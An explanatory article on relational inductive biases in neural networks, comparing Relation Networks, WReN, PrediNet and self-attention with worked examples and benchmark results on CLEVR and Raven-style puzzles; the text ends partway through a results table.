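# Relational inductive biases in neural networks: what Relation Networks, WReN and PrediNet gain, and whether that is enough for recursive generalisation

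## What are a relational bias and a compositional mechanism?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Most networks that process images start from pixels and have no built-in representation of objects or of relations between them, such as having the same colour. A relational inductive bias is a design feature that makes a network compute with a collection of objects and the relations between them. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind published three such designs: the Relation Network, the Wild Relation Network (WReN) and PrediNet. They hoped that a network that learned a relation on some objects could then apply it to others.

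Klinger, Adjodah and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models*, suspected that a relational bias may not help unless the network also has a compositional mechanism, which is some means of applying a learned relation repeatedly, each time to the previous result. A network can have a relational bias without such a mechanism.

### Inductive bias

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Ten points on a graph may lie close to a straight line, but a sufficiently wiggly curve passes through all ten exactly, and the points alone don't determine which to prefer. An inductive bias is anything that leads a learning system to prefer one solution to another independently of the data, a definition that *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) takes from earlier work. Fitting a straight line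 by least squares has a strong inductive bias because it rules out every curve in advance. A penalty on large weights is also an inductive bias, as is a network's architecture, meaning the pattern in which its units connect and share weights. An inductive bias usually lets a system learn from fewer examples but makes it less flexible, and performance suffers if the bias does not match the problem.

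The multilayer perceptron (MLP) has a very weak architectural bias. It is a stack of fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below, with its own weights. Any part of the input can affect any part of the output, and what the network learns about one corner of an image does not carry over to another.

The convolutional network (CNN) is a familiar example of a stronger bias. It slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are the most relevant to one another (locality) and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both assumptions suit natural images, where nearby pixels tend to vary together and the statistics are similar across regions.

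*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, a deep CNN with shortcuts. Each shortcut adds a block's input x to the output F(x) of its layers, so the layers have to learn only how the result should differ from x. This makes networks of more than a hundred layers trainable. The relational designs are compared with three ordinary networks, the MLP, the CNN and the ResNet.

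Locality is a drawback when the things to compare are far apart. Jiang, Minervini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Grid-to-Graph* that in a CNN whose kernel moves one cell at a time, information needs about N layers to reach a cell N steps away. Larger strides reduce the number of layers needed. Shallow CNNs often rely on fully connected layers at the end to relate distant cells, but the bias in those layers is weak. Many relations also do not depend on distance. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a ball that can be to the left of a square whether they are a centimetre or a kilometre apart.

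### Entities and relations

Battaglia and colleagues use "relational inductive bias" to mean biases that "impose constraints on relationships and interactions among entities in a learning process", though they say this is not a precise, formal definition. An entity is an element with attributes, such as an object with a size and a mass. A relation is a property that holds between entities, such as "heavier than". A rule maps entities and relations to other entities and relations, and in a neural network the rule is a learned function.

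This definition is broad enough to include even a CNN, with pixels as the entities, closeness as the relation and the kernel as the rule. Klinger and colleagues class the MLP, the CNN and the ResNet as standard networks and reserve "relational" for architectures designed to extract relations. In this narrower sense, which is more useful for comparing architectures, a relational inductive bias is an architectural constraint that makes a network compute with entities and the relations between them, however far apart the entities are.

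Battaglia and colleagues illustrate the idea with a solar system. To find its centre of mass, a network needs only a sum over the planets, and no relations come into it. To predict where each planet will be a little later, it has to take account of the pull of every planet on every other. One can write the new state of planet i as

x′ᵢ = f(xᵢ, Σⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where g computes the force that planet j exerts on planet i, the sum adds up these forces, and f turns the total into a new position and velocity. The bias lies in using the same g for every pair.

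That decision makes the order of the planets irrelevant, whereas an MLP that receives them as one long list might in the worst case have to learn each of the 40,320 orderings of eight planets separately. It also lets the formula work unchanged for three planets or nine, and it provides many training examples for g from a single scene. For example, four balls, each joined to all the others by springs, provide twelve.

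### How an image becomes a set of entities

Unlike a system of planets, an image is not already divided into objects, so a CNN usually processes it first. A convolutional layer with k kernels produces a grid called a feature map, in which each cell holds k numbers that summarise one patch of the image. *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017) treats each cell of a d by d map as an object, after tagging it with a coordinate for its position, which gives d² objects. Zambaldi and colleagues do nearly the same. So does *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture* (Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2019), which appends the x and y coordinates to the end of each cell's list of numbers. An 8 by 8 map made with 24 kernels then gives 64 objects of 26 numbers each.

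The network needs the coordinates because, once the cells become an unordered set, nothing else records where each cell was. Without them, it could not compute a relation such as "left of".

An "entity" in these networks is a vector that the network treats as an object, and it need not correspond to an object that a person would pick out. Santoro and colleagues say that a cell may contain background, a texture or several physical objects, and they consider this flexibility useful. Battaglia and colleagues are more wary, and list extracting true entities from raw images as an open problem that no single method reliably solved when they wrote. If a key and its lock fall within the same cell, for example, a function that compares cells has no pair to compare. If an object spreads over four cells, the network has to learn that they belong together. The number of pairs also grows with the square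 of the number of entities, so 64 cells make 4,096 ordered pairs, counting each cell with itself.

### Applying the same relation again

Box-World, a grid game that Zambaldi and colleagues devised, provides a compact example of relations that build on one another. Coloured keys open locks of the same colour, each lock guards another key, and the last one guards a gem. Klinger and colleagues define a valid chain in two clauses, which in plain words are:

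- A gem alone is a solution.
- A key, then a lock of the key's colour, then a solution, is also a solution.

The definition is recursive because its second clause refers to the thing it defines. A chain of two links might be blue key, blue lock, red key, red lock, gem. The blue key matches the blue lock, so the chain is a solution if the rest of it (red key, red lock, gem) is one. The red key matches the red lock, which leaves only the gem, and a gem alone is a solution by the first clause. The whole chain is therefore a solution, and establishing this took two colour checks and one check for the gem.

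A chain of four links takes more steps of the same sort.

| Step | Check | What remains to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue key and blue lock match | Red key, red lock, green key, green lock, yellow key, yellow lock, gem |
| 2 | Red key and red lock match | Green key, green lock, yellow key, yellow lock, gem |
| 3 | Green key and green lock match | Yellow key, yellow lock, gem |
| 4 | Yellow key and yellow lock match | Gem |
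| 5 | A gem alone is a solution | Nothing |

After step 2, a chain of two links remains, which differs from the first example only in its colours. Anyone who can judge two links can therefore judge four, or forty, without new knowledge, as long as they can continue the process.

A compositional mechanism is a part of the architecture that gives a network that ability by feeding the result of one relation into the next, as many times as the input requires. The solar-system formula reuses g too, but applies it to each pair independently, whereas each check in the chain starts from what the previous one left over. The two clauses also assume that the keys and locks are already in order. In Box-World they are scattered around a room, and working out which key comes next requires knowing which lock has just opened and what sits beside it.

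A recurrent network provides such a mechanism by applying one rule at every step of a sequence and passing its internal state along. Recursive networks for language follow the grammatical tree of a sentence and combine two phrases at a time with the same learned function. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) calls these recursive models "compositional by design", because the tree fixes the order of the steps and the model only has to learn the function.

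Recursive generalisation means learning a rule from short chains and applying it correctly to longer ones. A compositional mechanism should make this possible, but short chains do not determine the rule. Suppose that a network trains only on chains of one and two links. Both "every lock matches its key" and "the first two locks match their keys, and the rest does not matter" fit all of its examples. On a chain of four links that breaks at the third, the first rule correctly rejects the chain, while the second accepts it. More examples of one or two links cannot separate the two rules, so the learning system needs an inductive bias towards the rule that checks every link.

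### Longer chains and unfamiliar objects

Much of the disagreement about neural networks and composition comes from mixing up different meanings of "generalisation". Hupkes and colleagues separated five of them and designed a test for each. *Productivity* is the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training. They test it with an artificial language of nested string-editing instructions, in which, for example, an instruction to reverse a string can sit inside an instruction to append it to another. *Substitutivity* is the principle, from philosophical logic, that replacing part of an expression with a synonym doesn't change the meaning of the whole. They test it by introducing artificial synonyms and measuring whether a model's output changes when one replaces another. The categories are still in use. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025), for example,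 scores both quantum and neural models on them.

Klinger and colleagues apply both terms to images and define the second, substitutivity, more loosely. They use it to mean generalising a learned relation to different objects of the same type at the same depth of composition. This requires more than swapping synonyms, because a red key and a purple key play the same role but, unlike synonyms, differ in meaning.

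In the example of keys and locks, training on chains of two links and testing on chains of four tests productivity. Training with blue, red and green keys and testing with purple ones, still in chains of two, tests substitutivity. A network that had learned "same colour" as a general relation would pass the purple test even if it couldn't follow chains of more than two links. A network that had only memorised which blue, red and green pairs go together might follow chains of any length, but it would fail at the first purple key. Success on one test is therefore weak evidence of success on the other. A relational bias seems likely to help most with new objects, and a compositional mechanism with longer chains.

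### Two expectations

Battaglia and colleagues want networks to achieve combinatorial generalisation, which means constructing new inferences, predictions and behaviours from known building blocks. They expect relational structure to help because it lets a network reuse what it has learned. In a graph network, their general design, entities are the nodes of a graph and relations are its edges. The network applies one learned function to every edge and another to every node, so it can process graphs of any size and shape, including those that represent new systems made of familiar parts. The successes they cite come from areas such as physical simulation, planning and combinatorial optimisation. In most of these, the entities are given as part of the problem, so it remains unclear how much of the benefit would remain if a network had to find its entities in pixels.

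They concede that recursion and conditional iteration are not straightforward to represent with graphs and need at least some additional assumptions. Their framework also lets a designer run the same block several times in a row, which is called message passing. After m rounds, each node can have received information from nodes up to m links away. A graph network that does this already has something close to a compositional mechanism, so its successes cannot all be credited to the relational bias.

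Klinger and colleagues suspect that a relational bias is "perhaps not helpful without an additional compositional bias" that lets the network use its learned relations recursively. This could mean only that a relational bias alone does not get a network to chains longer than those it trained on. It would take a network that judged long chains correctly with no repeated step in its design to refute that. A stronger reading, closer to their wording, is that the bias brings no benefit at all without a mechanism for composition. A relational network that did better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar objects, at a fixed chain length, would be enough to refute this reading. They also suspect that adding such a mechanism would help, but their experiments could not test this because none of the networks they compared had an explicit bias towards composition.

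## How do Relation Networks, WReN and PrediNet compute relations?

Each of the three DeepMind designs is a module that sits between a CNN and an MLP. The CNN supplies entity vectors, the module compares them, and the MLP turns the result into an answer. Training normally adjusts all the parts together, so the CNN can learn features that suit the comparisons.

### The Relation Network

A Relation Network applies the same relation-finding function g to every pair of objects. *Discovering objects and their relations from entangled scene representations* (Raposo, Santoro and colleagues, 2017) derives this design from a table with one row per object and one column per feature, such as colour, size or position. If g received the whole table at once, it would have to learn which numbers describe the same object. If it received one row at a time, it could not compare objects. In the paper's example,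 the size of one animal is not enough to tell whether it is predator or prey to another. The network therefore gives g two rows at a time.

This produces one result per pair, in a list whose order depends on how the objects happened to be numbered. To remove that dependence, Raposo and colleagues combine the results with an operation for which order and grouping make no difference, and they choose addition. The complete formula is

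RN(O) = f( Σᵢ,ⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) )

where O is the set of objects and f and g are both MLPs. The output of g is a vector, the sum adds these vectors number by number, and f turns the total into an answer. Unlike the solar-system formula, which keeps a separate sum for each planet, this one sums over i as well as j. A single vector is left for the whole scene.

Sharing g makes the comparison easier to learn but requires more computation. Santoro and colleagues explain that an MLP that received all n objects together would have to learn the same comparison n² times, once for each place a pair could occupy in its input. A Relation Network learns the comparison once but has to run it n² times, so doubling the width and height of the feature map multiplies the number of runs by 16.

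To answer questions about images, Santoro and colleagues also give g a vector q that encodes the question, so each term becomes g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q). They do this because the question determines which relations matter. If it is about a large sphere, the relations between small cubes are probably irrelevant. Because g depends on q, every new question about the same image requires another pass over all the pairs. Santoro and colleagues suggest that a later version could skip pairs known to be unrelated, or use attention to filter the pairs.

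### WReN

The Wild Relation Network applies this module to matrix puzzles like those John Raven devised as an intelligence test in the 1930s. Each puzzle is a 3 by 3 grid of pictures, called panels, with the last one missing. The solver has to work out the grid's rule, such as an increase in the number of shapes along each row, and pick the missing panel from eight candidates. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) named the design after Raven's wife, Mary Wild, who worked on the test with him.

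In WReN an entity is a whole panel, where the Relation Network for images used a cell of a feature map. The computation has four steps:

1. A small CNN processes each panel separately. The network attaches a label for the panel's place in the grid and projects the result to a vector of 256 numbers.
2. The eight context panels x₁ to x₈ and one candidate cₖ form a set Xₖ of nine vectors.
3. A Relation Network turns this set into a single score, sₖ = f( Σ g(y, z) ), where y and z run over all the vectors in Xₖ.
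4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 for each of the eight candidates, with the same weights, and applies a softmax to the eight scores.

A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total:

softmax(s)ₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ)

If one candidate scores 3 and the other seven score 0, the softmax gives the first a weight of about 0.74. Training increases the weight of the correct candidate. The candidates influence one another only in the softmax, the last step, because the Relation Network receives them one at a time.

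The network needs the labels in step 1 because a sum over pairs is the same whatever order the panels are in. Without the labels, it could not distinguish a row of one, two and three shapes from a row of three, one and two.

Nine vectors make 81 ordered pairs, counting each vector with itself, so eight candidates require 648 runs of g. The 64 pairs made up only of context panels are identical for every candidate, which leaves 200 distinct comparisons, far fewer than the thousands that a feature map needs. However, because g compares only whole panels, the CNN has to extract any relation between two shapes in the same panel.

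Some of the puzzles' rules also involve three panels. Under an exclusive-or rule, for instance, a shape appears in the third panel of a row if exactly one of the first two panels contains it. No single pair of panels is enough to check this, so the sum of g's output vectors has to preserve the relevant information from each pair for f to combine.

### PrediNet

PrediNet uses attention to choose which pairs of entities to compare, as Santoro and colleagues had suggested. Its k heads are copies of the same small circuit working in parallel, and each picks one pair. Shanahan and colleagues describe three stages. Attention selects the two entities, binding puts them into the first two places of a set of relations, and evaluation computes a number for each relation.

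The input is a matrix L with one row per cell of the feature map. In the published experiments, images of 36 by 36 pixels give a 5 by 5 map, so L has 25 rows. Each row has 34 numbers, 32 from the CNN and two for the cell's x and y coordinates. A head computes

Q₁ = flatten(L) W_Q1

Q₂ = flatten(L) W_Q2

K = L W_K

where each W is a matrix of learned weights and flatten(L) lays the 25 rows end to end as one list of 850 numbers. K contains a short vector for each cell, called its key. Q₁ and Q₂ are the head's two queries, which are vectors of the same length as a key and act as descriptions of what to look for. The head then matches each query against all the keys:

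E₁ = softmax(Q₁ Kᵀ) L

E₂ = softmax(Q₂ Kᵀ) L

The product Q₁Kᵀ is a list of 25 scores, one per cell, and a cell scores highly if its key points in the same direction as the query. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and E₁ is the weighted average of the rows of L. E₁ is practically a copy of one cell if that cell has nearly all the weight, and a blend of cells if the weight is spread out. When Shanahan and colleagues plotted the weights of trained networks, most of the attention fell on the centres of single objects, though some heads focused on corners or halves of objects and others spread their attention widely.

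Evaluation is a subtraction:

D = E₁ W_S − E₂ W_S

Each of the j columns of the matrix W_S defines a scale on which any entity has a position. D contains the difference between the two entities on each scale. The head outputs D followed by the coordinates of both entities, which makes j + 4 numbers. PrediNet joins the outputs of its k heads into one vector, R\*, of length k(j + 4). With the published 32 heads and 16 relations, R\* contains 32 × 20 = 640 numbers.

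All heads share W_K and W_S, so they choose from the same candidates and compute the same relations, but each head has its own W_Q1 and W_Q2 and can therefore choose a different pair. In effect, PrediNet computes the same 16 relations for 32 pairs. With keys of 16 numbers, W_K and W_S have 544 weights each, whereas the query matrices have 870,400 in total. Nearly all of what PrediNet can learn is therefore about choosing pairs rather than comparing them. For Atari games, which have larger inputs, Shanahan and colleagues replaced the query matrices with a small CNN followed by a linear layer.

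The queries also make PrediNet sensitive to the order of the entities, unlike a Relation Network. Flattening L gives each row its own weights, so reordering the rows would change the queries. This does no harm when the rows are cells of a grid, which always come in the same order, but it is less suitable for a set of objects without a natural order. To test PrediNet on such sets, Spies, Russo and Shanahan (2022) changed the attention rule in *Sparse Relational Reasoning with Object-Centric Representations* to compute queries from each object separately.

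### Self-attention

Self-attention is a fourth way to relate entities, and the one that Zambaldi and colleagues chose for their Box-World agent. It also uses queries and keys, but here every entity has its own query qᵢ, key kᵢ and value vᵢ, all computed from the entity's vector by learned matrices. For entity i, the operation multiplies qᵢ with every key to get one score per entity, turns the scores into weights wᵢⱼ with a softmax, and returns the weighted mixture of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ. For all entities at once, this is

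A = softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values as rows, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Several heads usually run side by side. Zambaldi and colleagues join the heads' outputs, pass them through a small MLP and add the result to the entity's original vector.

*Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a form of message passing on a graph in which every entity connects to every other. The paper also describes a Relation Network as invariant, so shuffling the entities leaves its output unchanged, and self-attention as equivariant, so shuffling the entities shuffles the output vectors in the same way.

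| Design | What it compares | Output | Effect of reordering the entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation Network | Every pair, with an MLP | One vector for the scene | None |
| WReN | Every pair among nine panels, with an MLP | One score per candidate | None, if each panel keeps its label |
| PrediNet | One pair per head, by subtraction | j + 4 numbers per head | The output may change |
| Self-attention | Every pair, by multiplying queries and keys | One vector per entity | The output vectors change order in the same way |

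The most important difference between the designs is their output. Self-attention returns as many vectors as it receives, so a second round of attention can start from the results of the first. The other designs do not return a set of entities.

A Relation Network or PrediNet includes the result of comparing two entities in its output, whereas self-attention uses the comparison only as a weight that controls how much of one entity's value goes into another's new vector. *CoRelNet*, a later and very simple design, keeps the weights but drops the values. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) describes its output as the table of similarities between all pairs of entities.

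### A scene with three coloured objects

A scene with a red object on the left, a blue one in the middle and another red one on the right makes these differences concrete. Suppose that each object's vector lists its amounts of red, green and blue, and then its x and y coordinates:

- left: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- middle: (0, 0, 1, 1, 0)
- right: (1, 0, 0, 2, 0)

The weights below are chosen by hand for illustration, where a real network would learn its own.

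**Relation Network.** Let g output a single number:

g(oᵢ, oⱼ) = max(0, redᵢ + redⱼ − 1) + max(0, greenᵢ + greenⱼ − 1) + max(0, blueᵢ + blueⱼ − 1)

This is something that a small MLP can compute, because max(0, ·) is the standard operation in its units. For two red objects the first term is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the others are 0. For a red and a blue object all three terms are 0. The nine ordered pairs give:

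| | Left (red) | Middle (blue) | Right (red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left (red)** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Middle (blue)** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Right (red)** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is 5. Three objects of different colours would give 3, because each object still matches itself, and three of the same colour would give 9. f only has to subtract 3 and halve the result to get the number of matching pairs, which is 1 here.

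"Same colour" therefore appears in the output as a contribution to a total. The total doesn't show which two objects match, since a scene in which the left and middle objects were red would also give 5. For f to use this information, g has to include it in its output. For example, g could output a second number, equal to the x coordinate of the first object when the colours match and 0 otherwise. This number sums to 5 when the outer two objects match, 4 when the left and middle ones do, and 6 when the middle and right ones do. A Relation Network can track the identities of objects in this way, but its structure doesn't require it to.

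Suppose that W_K in one PrediNet head picks out the x coordinate, so that the keys are 0, 1 and 2, and that the head's two queries are −10 and 10. The query −10 gives the scores 0, −10 and −20, and the softmax puts more than 99.99 per cent of the weight on the left object. The query 10 does the same for the right object. E₁ and E₂ are then almost exact copies of the two red objects' vectors.

Let W_S have two columns. The colour scale puts red at 1, green at 0 and blue at −1, and the position scale is simply the x coordinate. The left object has the values (1, 0) on these scales and the right object has (1, 2), so D = (0, −2). With the coordinates added, the head's output is

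(0, −2, 0, 0, 2, 0)

The 0 in first place means that the two objects have the same colour. If the head had picked the left and middle objects, the output would have been (2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0), with the 2 meaning that the colours differ. Unlike the sum, this output shows where the two objects are, but it covers only one pair, so covering all three takes three heads. A real 5 by 5 feature map has 300 pairs of different cells and the published PrediNet has 32 heads, so it matters a great deal which pairs the heads pick.

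Subtraction also discards the colour itself. If both objects were green, the head's output would be the same, because it records only that the colours are equal. Spies and colleagues suspect that this is one reason PrediNet did worse than a Relation Network on questions about a single object, such as its colour. They suggest adding an empty entity to the input, so that a head could compare an object with the empty entity and keep the object's features.

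Now suppose that both outer objects are a new colour, purple, which is half red and half blue, or (0.5, 0, 0.5). The PrediNet head still outputs a colour difference of 0, because subtracting equal vectors gives 0 for any colour. The g above treats the two identical purple objects as different, because each of its terms is 0. It was correct for red, green and blue only because it checked for each of them separately, and applying it to every pair repeats the mistake wherever two purple objects are compared. An MLP could also learn a g that works for purple, but training on examples in the three original colours doesn't guarantee that it will.

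The head makes a different mistake. It maps both purple and green to 0 on its colour scale, so it would treat a purple object and a green object as the same colour. A second colour scale would separate them, and the published PrediNet has 16 scales.

**Self-attention.** Suppose the queries and keys encode colour, so that two objects of the same colour get a score of 10 and any others get 0. The values are the objects' own vectors. The left object then attends about equally to itself and the right object, and the result is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), which describes something red at the midpoint between them. A single red object at that position would have produced the same vector. The weights (½, 0, ½) show clearly which objects have the same colour, but the output reflects this only through its effect on the mixture.

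### Reading PrediNet's output as logic

PrediNet's name refers to predicate logic, in which a statement such as larger(a, b) says that a relation holds between particular objects. Shanahan and colleagues designed the module so that one could translate its output into such statements. They write the output as

Ψ ≡ ⋀ₕ ⋀ᵢ ψᵢ(dᵢʰ, e₁ʰ, e₂ʰ)

where ⋀ means "and", h runs over the k heads and i over the j relations. Each ψᵢ(d, e₁, e₂) is the statement that e₁ and e₂ differ by d on scale i. The head in the example makes two such statements: the left and right objects differ by 0 on the colour scale, and they differ by −2 on the position scale. The published network makes 32 × 16 = 512 statements about each image, and all of them are supposed to hold together. The remaining 128 of its 640 numbers are coordinates.

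To show that the translation works, Shanahan and colleagues exported the output of a small PrediNet as a program in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The network had 8 heads and 8 relations and was trained to recognise lines of three objects in which the outer two match. Because two heads may attend to the same object with slightly different weights, the researchers first used a clustering algorithm to group the attention patterns, which gave six distinct objects. The resulting program listed 64 statements, to which they added a few rules. They then queried it for relations that held with a small value between one object and any other, and Prolog returned four answers.

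The demonstration shows that the format is right but gives little information about the content. Shanahan and colleagues say they have no intuitive understanding of the relations in the program and did not intend the example to be especially meaningful. A learned scale need not correspond to colour, shape or any other named property.

In all the Relations Game and Atari experiments, PrediNet passed only the vector R\* to later layers. R\* lacks the full logical structure because it omits the queries, which specify what e₁ and e₂ refer to. In the Relations Game, an ordinary MLP took R\*'s 640 numbers as input, and no logical inference took place. PrediNet's results on these tasks are therefore evidence about the value of organising a vector into small comparisons, but they do not show whether a network can reason with the statements.

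Some evidence suggests that the plain vector keeps part of this organisation. Shanahan and colleagues trained a PrediNet to say whether two objects shared a colour, a shape, both or neither, then plotted the output of single heads for 10,000 images. In some heads, differences in colour and differences in shape lay along separate directions. They found nothing comparable in the heads of a self-attention network trained on the same task.

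Spies and colleagues tested the logical reading more directly. If each number in the output expresses a relation between two objects, a simple model should be able to predict it from those two objects' vectors. They fitted a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) to each number, then replaced the relational module with the trees and measured how much accuracy the network lost. Penalising the relation weights during training made the outputs behave more like separate two-object rules, but accurate trees still needed many branches, and the researchers concluded that the relations remained complex and hard to interpret.

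### One round of comparison

The Relation Network, WReN and PrediNet each compare entities in a single round. A Relation Network applies g thousands of times, but always to the original entities, and no run uses the result of another. WReN runs the whole module eight times, once per candidate, also independently. No PrediNet head receives the output of another head. Any further reasoning has to happen in the MLP that follows, whose number of layers is fixed before training.

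Soon after the Relation Network appeared, Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) objected in *Recurrent Relational Networks* that it could perform only a single relational operation. Spies and colleagues make the same objection to both the Relation Network and PrediNet, saying that neither module can apply a rule again to the rule's own output. PrediNet can use several heads to check the same relation on several pairs, but Spies and colleagues expect it to learn this only if the training task requires it.

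The result can't be fed straight back into the function g, because g takes pairs of entity vectors and the sum produces a single vector for the whole scene. Self-attention avoids this by returning a vector for each entity, and Zambaldi and colleagues stacked several rounds of it with the same weights. *FloydNet* (2026) instead keeps a vector for each ordered pair, and updates the relation from i to k by combining the relations from i to j and from j to k, for every possible j.

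Shanahan and colleagues were aware of the limitation. They presented PrediNet as a way to extract relations and left reasoning with them to later parts of a system. For that reasoning, they proposed stacking PrediNet modules or making them recurrent, so that the network could carry out the repeated steps of computation that logical deduction requires.

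## Does comparing pairs help with visual questions and Raven-style puzzles?

Comparing pairs helps a great deal with questions about pictures. On CLEVR, a large set of such questions, the Relation Network of Santoro and colleagues scored 95.5 per cent, while the best network they trained without pairwise comparison scored 76.6 per cent. WReN, which also compares pairs, beat ordinary networks on Raven-style puzzles, but by 2020 another design had scored 26 percentage points higher than WReN without comparing panels in pairs.

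### Questions about pictures

CLEVR is a dataset of questions about computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, which vary in colour, size and material. Some questions ask for a property of one object. Others ask whether two objects share a property, how many objects fit a description, whether any object does, or how two counts compare. Santoro and colleagues trained their network on about 700,000 questions about 70,000 scenes. A small CNN processed the scene, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that takes in one word at a time, turned the question into a vector.

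The main rival also had a CNN and an LSTM, but it combined them through attention, which weights parts of the image by their relevance to the question. Its published accuracy was 68.5 per cent. Santoro and colleagues made the comparison fairer by tuning the rival's settings and training all its parts together, which raised its accuracy to 76.6 per cent. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | All questions | Count | Exist | Compare counts | Property of one object | Compare properties |
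|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (LSTM) | 46.8 | 41.7 | 61.1 | 69.8 | 36.8 | 51.8 |
| CNN and LSTM | 52.3 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 49.3 | 53.0 |
| The same with attention, tuned | 76.6 | 64.4 | 82.7 | 77.4 | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| The same with a Relation Network | 95.5 | 90.1 | 97.8 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| People | 92.6 | 86.7 | 96.6 | 86.5 | 95.0 | 96.0 |

The Relation Network's lead over attention was largest for counting (26 points) and comparing properties (22 points), where relations matter most. It also led by 15 points on questions about one object, but many of these involve relations because they identify the object by its position relative to others. Most of the remaining errors seem to have little to do with processing the image, since accuracy rose only to 96.4 per cent when Santoro and colleagues replaced the image with an exact table of the objects' features.

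They then built a simpler dataset, Sort-of-CLEVR, to separate relational questions from non-relational ones. Each image shows six flat shapes, each a square or a circle and each in a different colour, so colour alone identifies an object. One non-relational question, for example, is whether the red object is on the left or the right. The relational questions are about the shape of the object nearest to or farthest from the green one, or how many objects have the same shape as the green one. The questions are given as codes of 11 binary digits, which removes any difficulty with language.

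For comparison, Santoro and colleagues kept the same CNN but replaced the Relation Network with an MLP that had the same number of layers and units, and more weights in total. Both networks exceeded 94 per cent on the non-relational questions. On the relational questions, the Relation Network again exceeded 94 per cent, while the MLP stopped improving at 63 per cent. The MLP reached 52.3 per cent on questions about the nearest or farthest object, where guessing would get about half right because the answer is always "square" or "circle".

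This is good evidence that pairwise comparison makes relations easier to learn, because little else differed between the two networks. The test images came from the same generator as the training images and contained the same six colours and two shapes, so the result gives no evidence about how the networks would handle new situations.

In the same paper, Santoro and colleagues also tested a Relation Network on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short texts, with each sentence as an entity. A network passes a task if it scores above 95 per cent, and theirs passed 18. It failed the tasks that require combining two supporting facts, by 3.1 points, and three supporting facts, by 11.5. For example, to say that a football is in the office, one has to combine the fact that Sandra picked it up with the fact that Sandra went to the office. These failures fit the suspicion that a single round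 of comparison is not enough for longer chains of reasoning, but the evidence is limited to two tasks and one trained network, which still scored about 83 per cent on three facts.

### How a PGM puzzle is built

Barrett and colleagues wanted to control exactly how test puzzles differ from training puzzles, so they generated their own. Their dataset, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), describes the rules of each puzzle with triples of a relation, a type of object and an attribute:

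- The relation is progression, exclusive-or (XOR), OR, AND or consistent union.
- The object is a shape or a line.
- The attribute is size, type, colour, position or number.

Colour here means a shade of grey. The triple (progression, shape, colour), for instance, means that the shade of the shapes increases from panel to panel along the rows or columns. Under OR, the third panel contains whatever appears in either of the first two, and under AND, only what appears in both. Consistent union means that the three panels draw on a common set of values, such as square, circle and triangle, in any order. Some combinations make no sense, such as a progression in line type, and excluding them leaves 29 triples.

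The generator first picks one to four triples. It then chooses values for the attributes they govern, fills in the remaining attributes and draws the panels. The remaining attributes may stay constant or vary at random as a distraction, provided they don't accidentally form another rule. Barrett and colleagues produced 1.2 million training puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles for each way of dividing the data.

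### WReN against ordinary networks

In the simplest split, called neutral, every triple can occur in both training and test, and only the test pictures are new. Guessing among the eight candidate answers is right 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Network | Accuracy on neutral puzzles (per cent) |
|---|---|
| WReN | 62.6 |
| Wild-ResNet | 48.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 42.0 |
| LSTM | 35.8 |
| CNN and MLP | 33.0 |
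| ResNet-50 with only the candidates | 22.4 |

The network in the last row was given only the candidate answers, without the other eight panels, and still scored about 10 points above chance, so the candidates alone contain a little information about the correct answer.

WReN has two advantages over an ordinary ResNet-50. It compares panels in pairs, and it scores one candidate answer at a time with the same weights. ResNet-50 receives all 16 panels at once, so it has to learn separately what a correct answer looks like in each of eight positions. The important control is Wild-ResNet, a ResNet that receives the eight context panels and one candidate and outputs a score, so it has only the second advantage. Scoring candidates separately accounts for about 6 points of the improvement over ResNet-50, leaving a 14.6-point gap between Wild-ResNet and WReN.

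Barrett and colleagues credit part of those points to the Relation Network. But WReN also passes each panel through a CNN separately before comparing any of them, while Wild-ResNet mixes all nine panels from its first layer. None of their experiments changes only the pairwise comparison.

WReN's errors also suggest that it struggled with more than relations. On puzzles with a single rule, accuracy varied fairly little with the relation, from 53.2 per cent for XOR to 64.7 per cent for OR. It varied far more with the attribute, from 26.4 per cent for size to 80.1 per cent for number. If the network could recognise a progression in number but not in size, its CNN probably represented size too imprecisely. Accuracy was also higher, at 78.3 per cent, on puzzles without distractions.

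### Familiar rules in unfamiliar puzzles

The other seven divisions, or regimes, each leave something out of the training puzzles and include it in every test puzzle. In the table, "familiar" is WReN's accuracy on fresh puzzles of the kind it trained on, and "test" is its accuracy on the new kind. The last column gives the test accuracy when the network also learned to explain its answers.

| Regime | What is new in the test puzzles | Familiar | Test | Test, with explanations |
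|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the pictures | 63.0 | 62.6 | 76.9 |
| Interpolation | Shades and sizes that lie between those in training | 79.0 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | Rules on two attributes that never had rules together | 46.7 | 27.2 | 51.7 |
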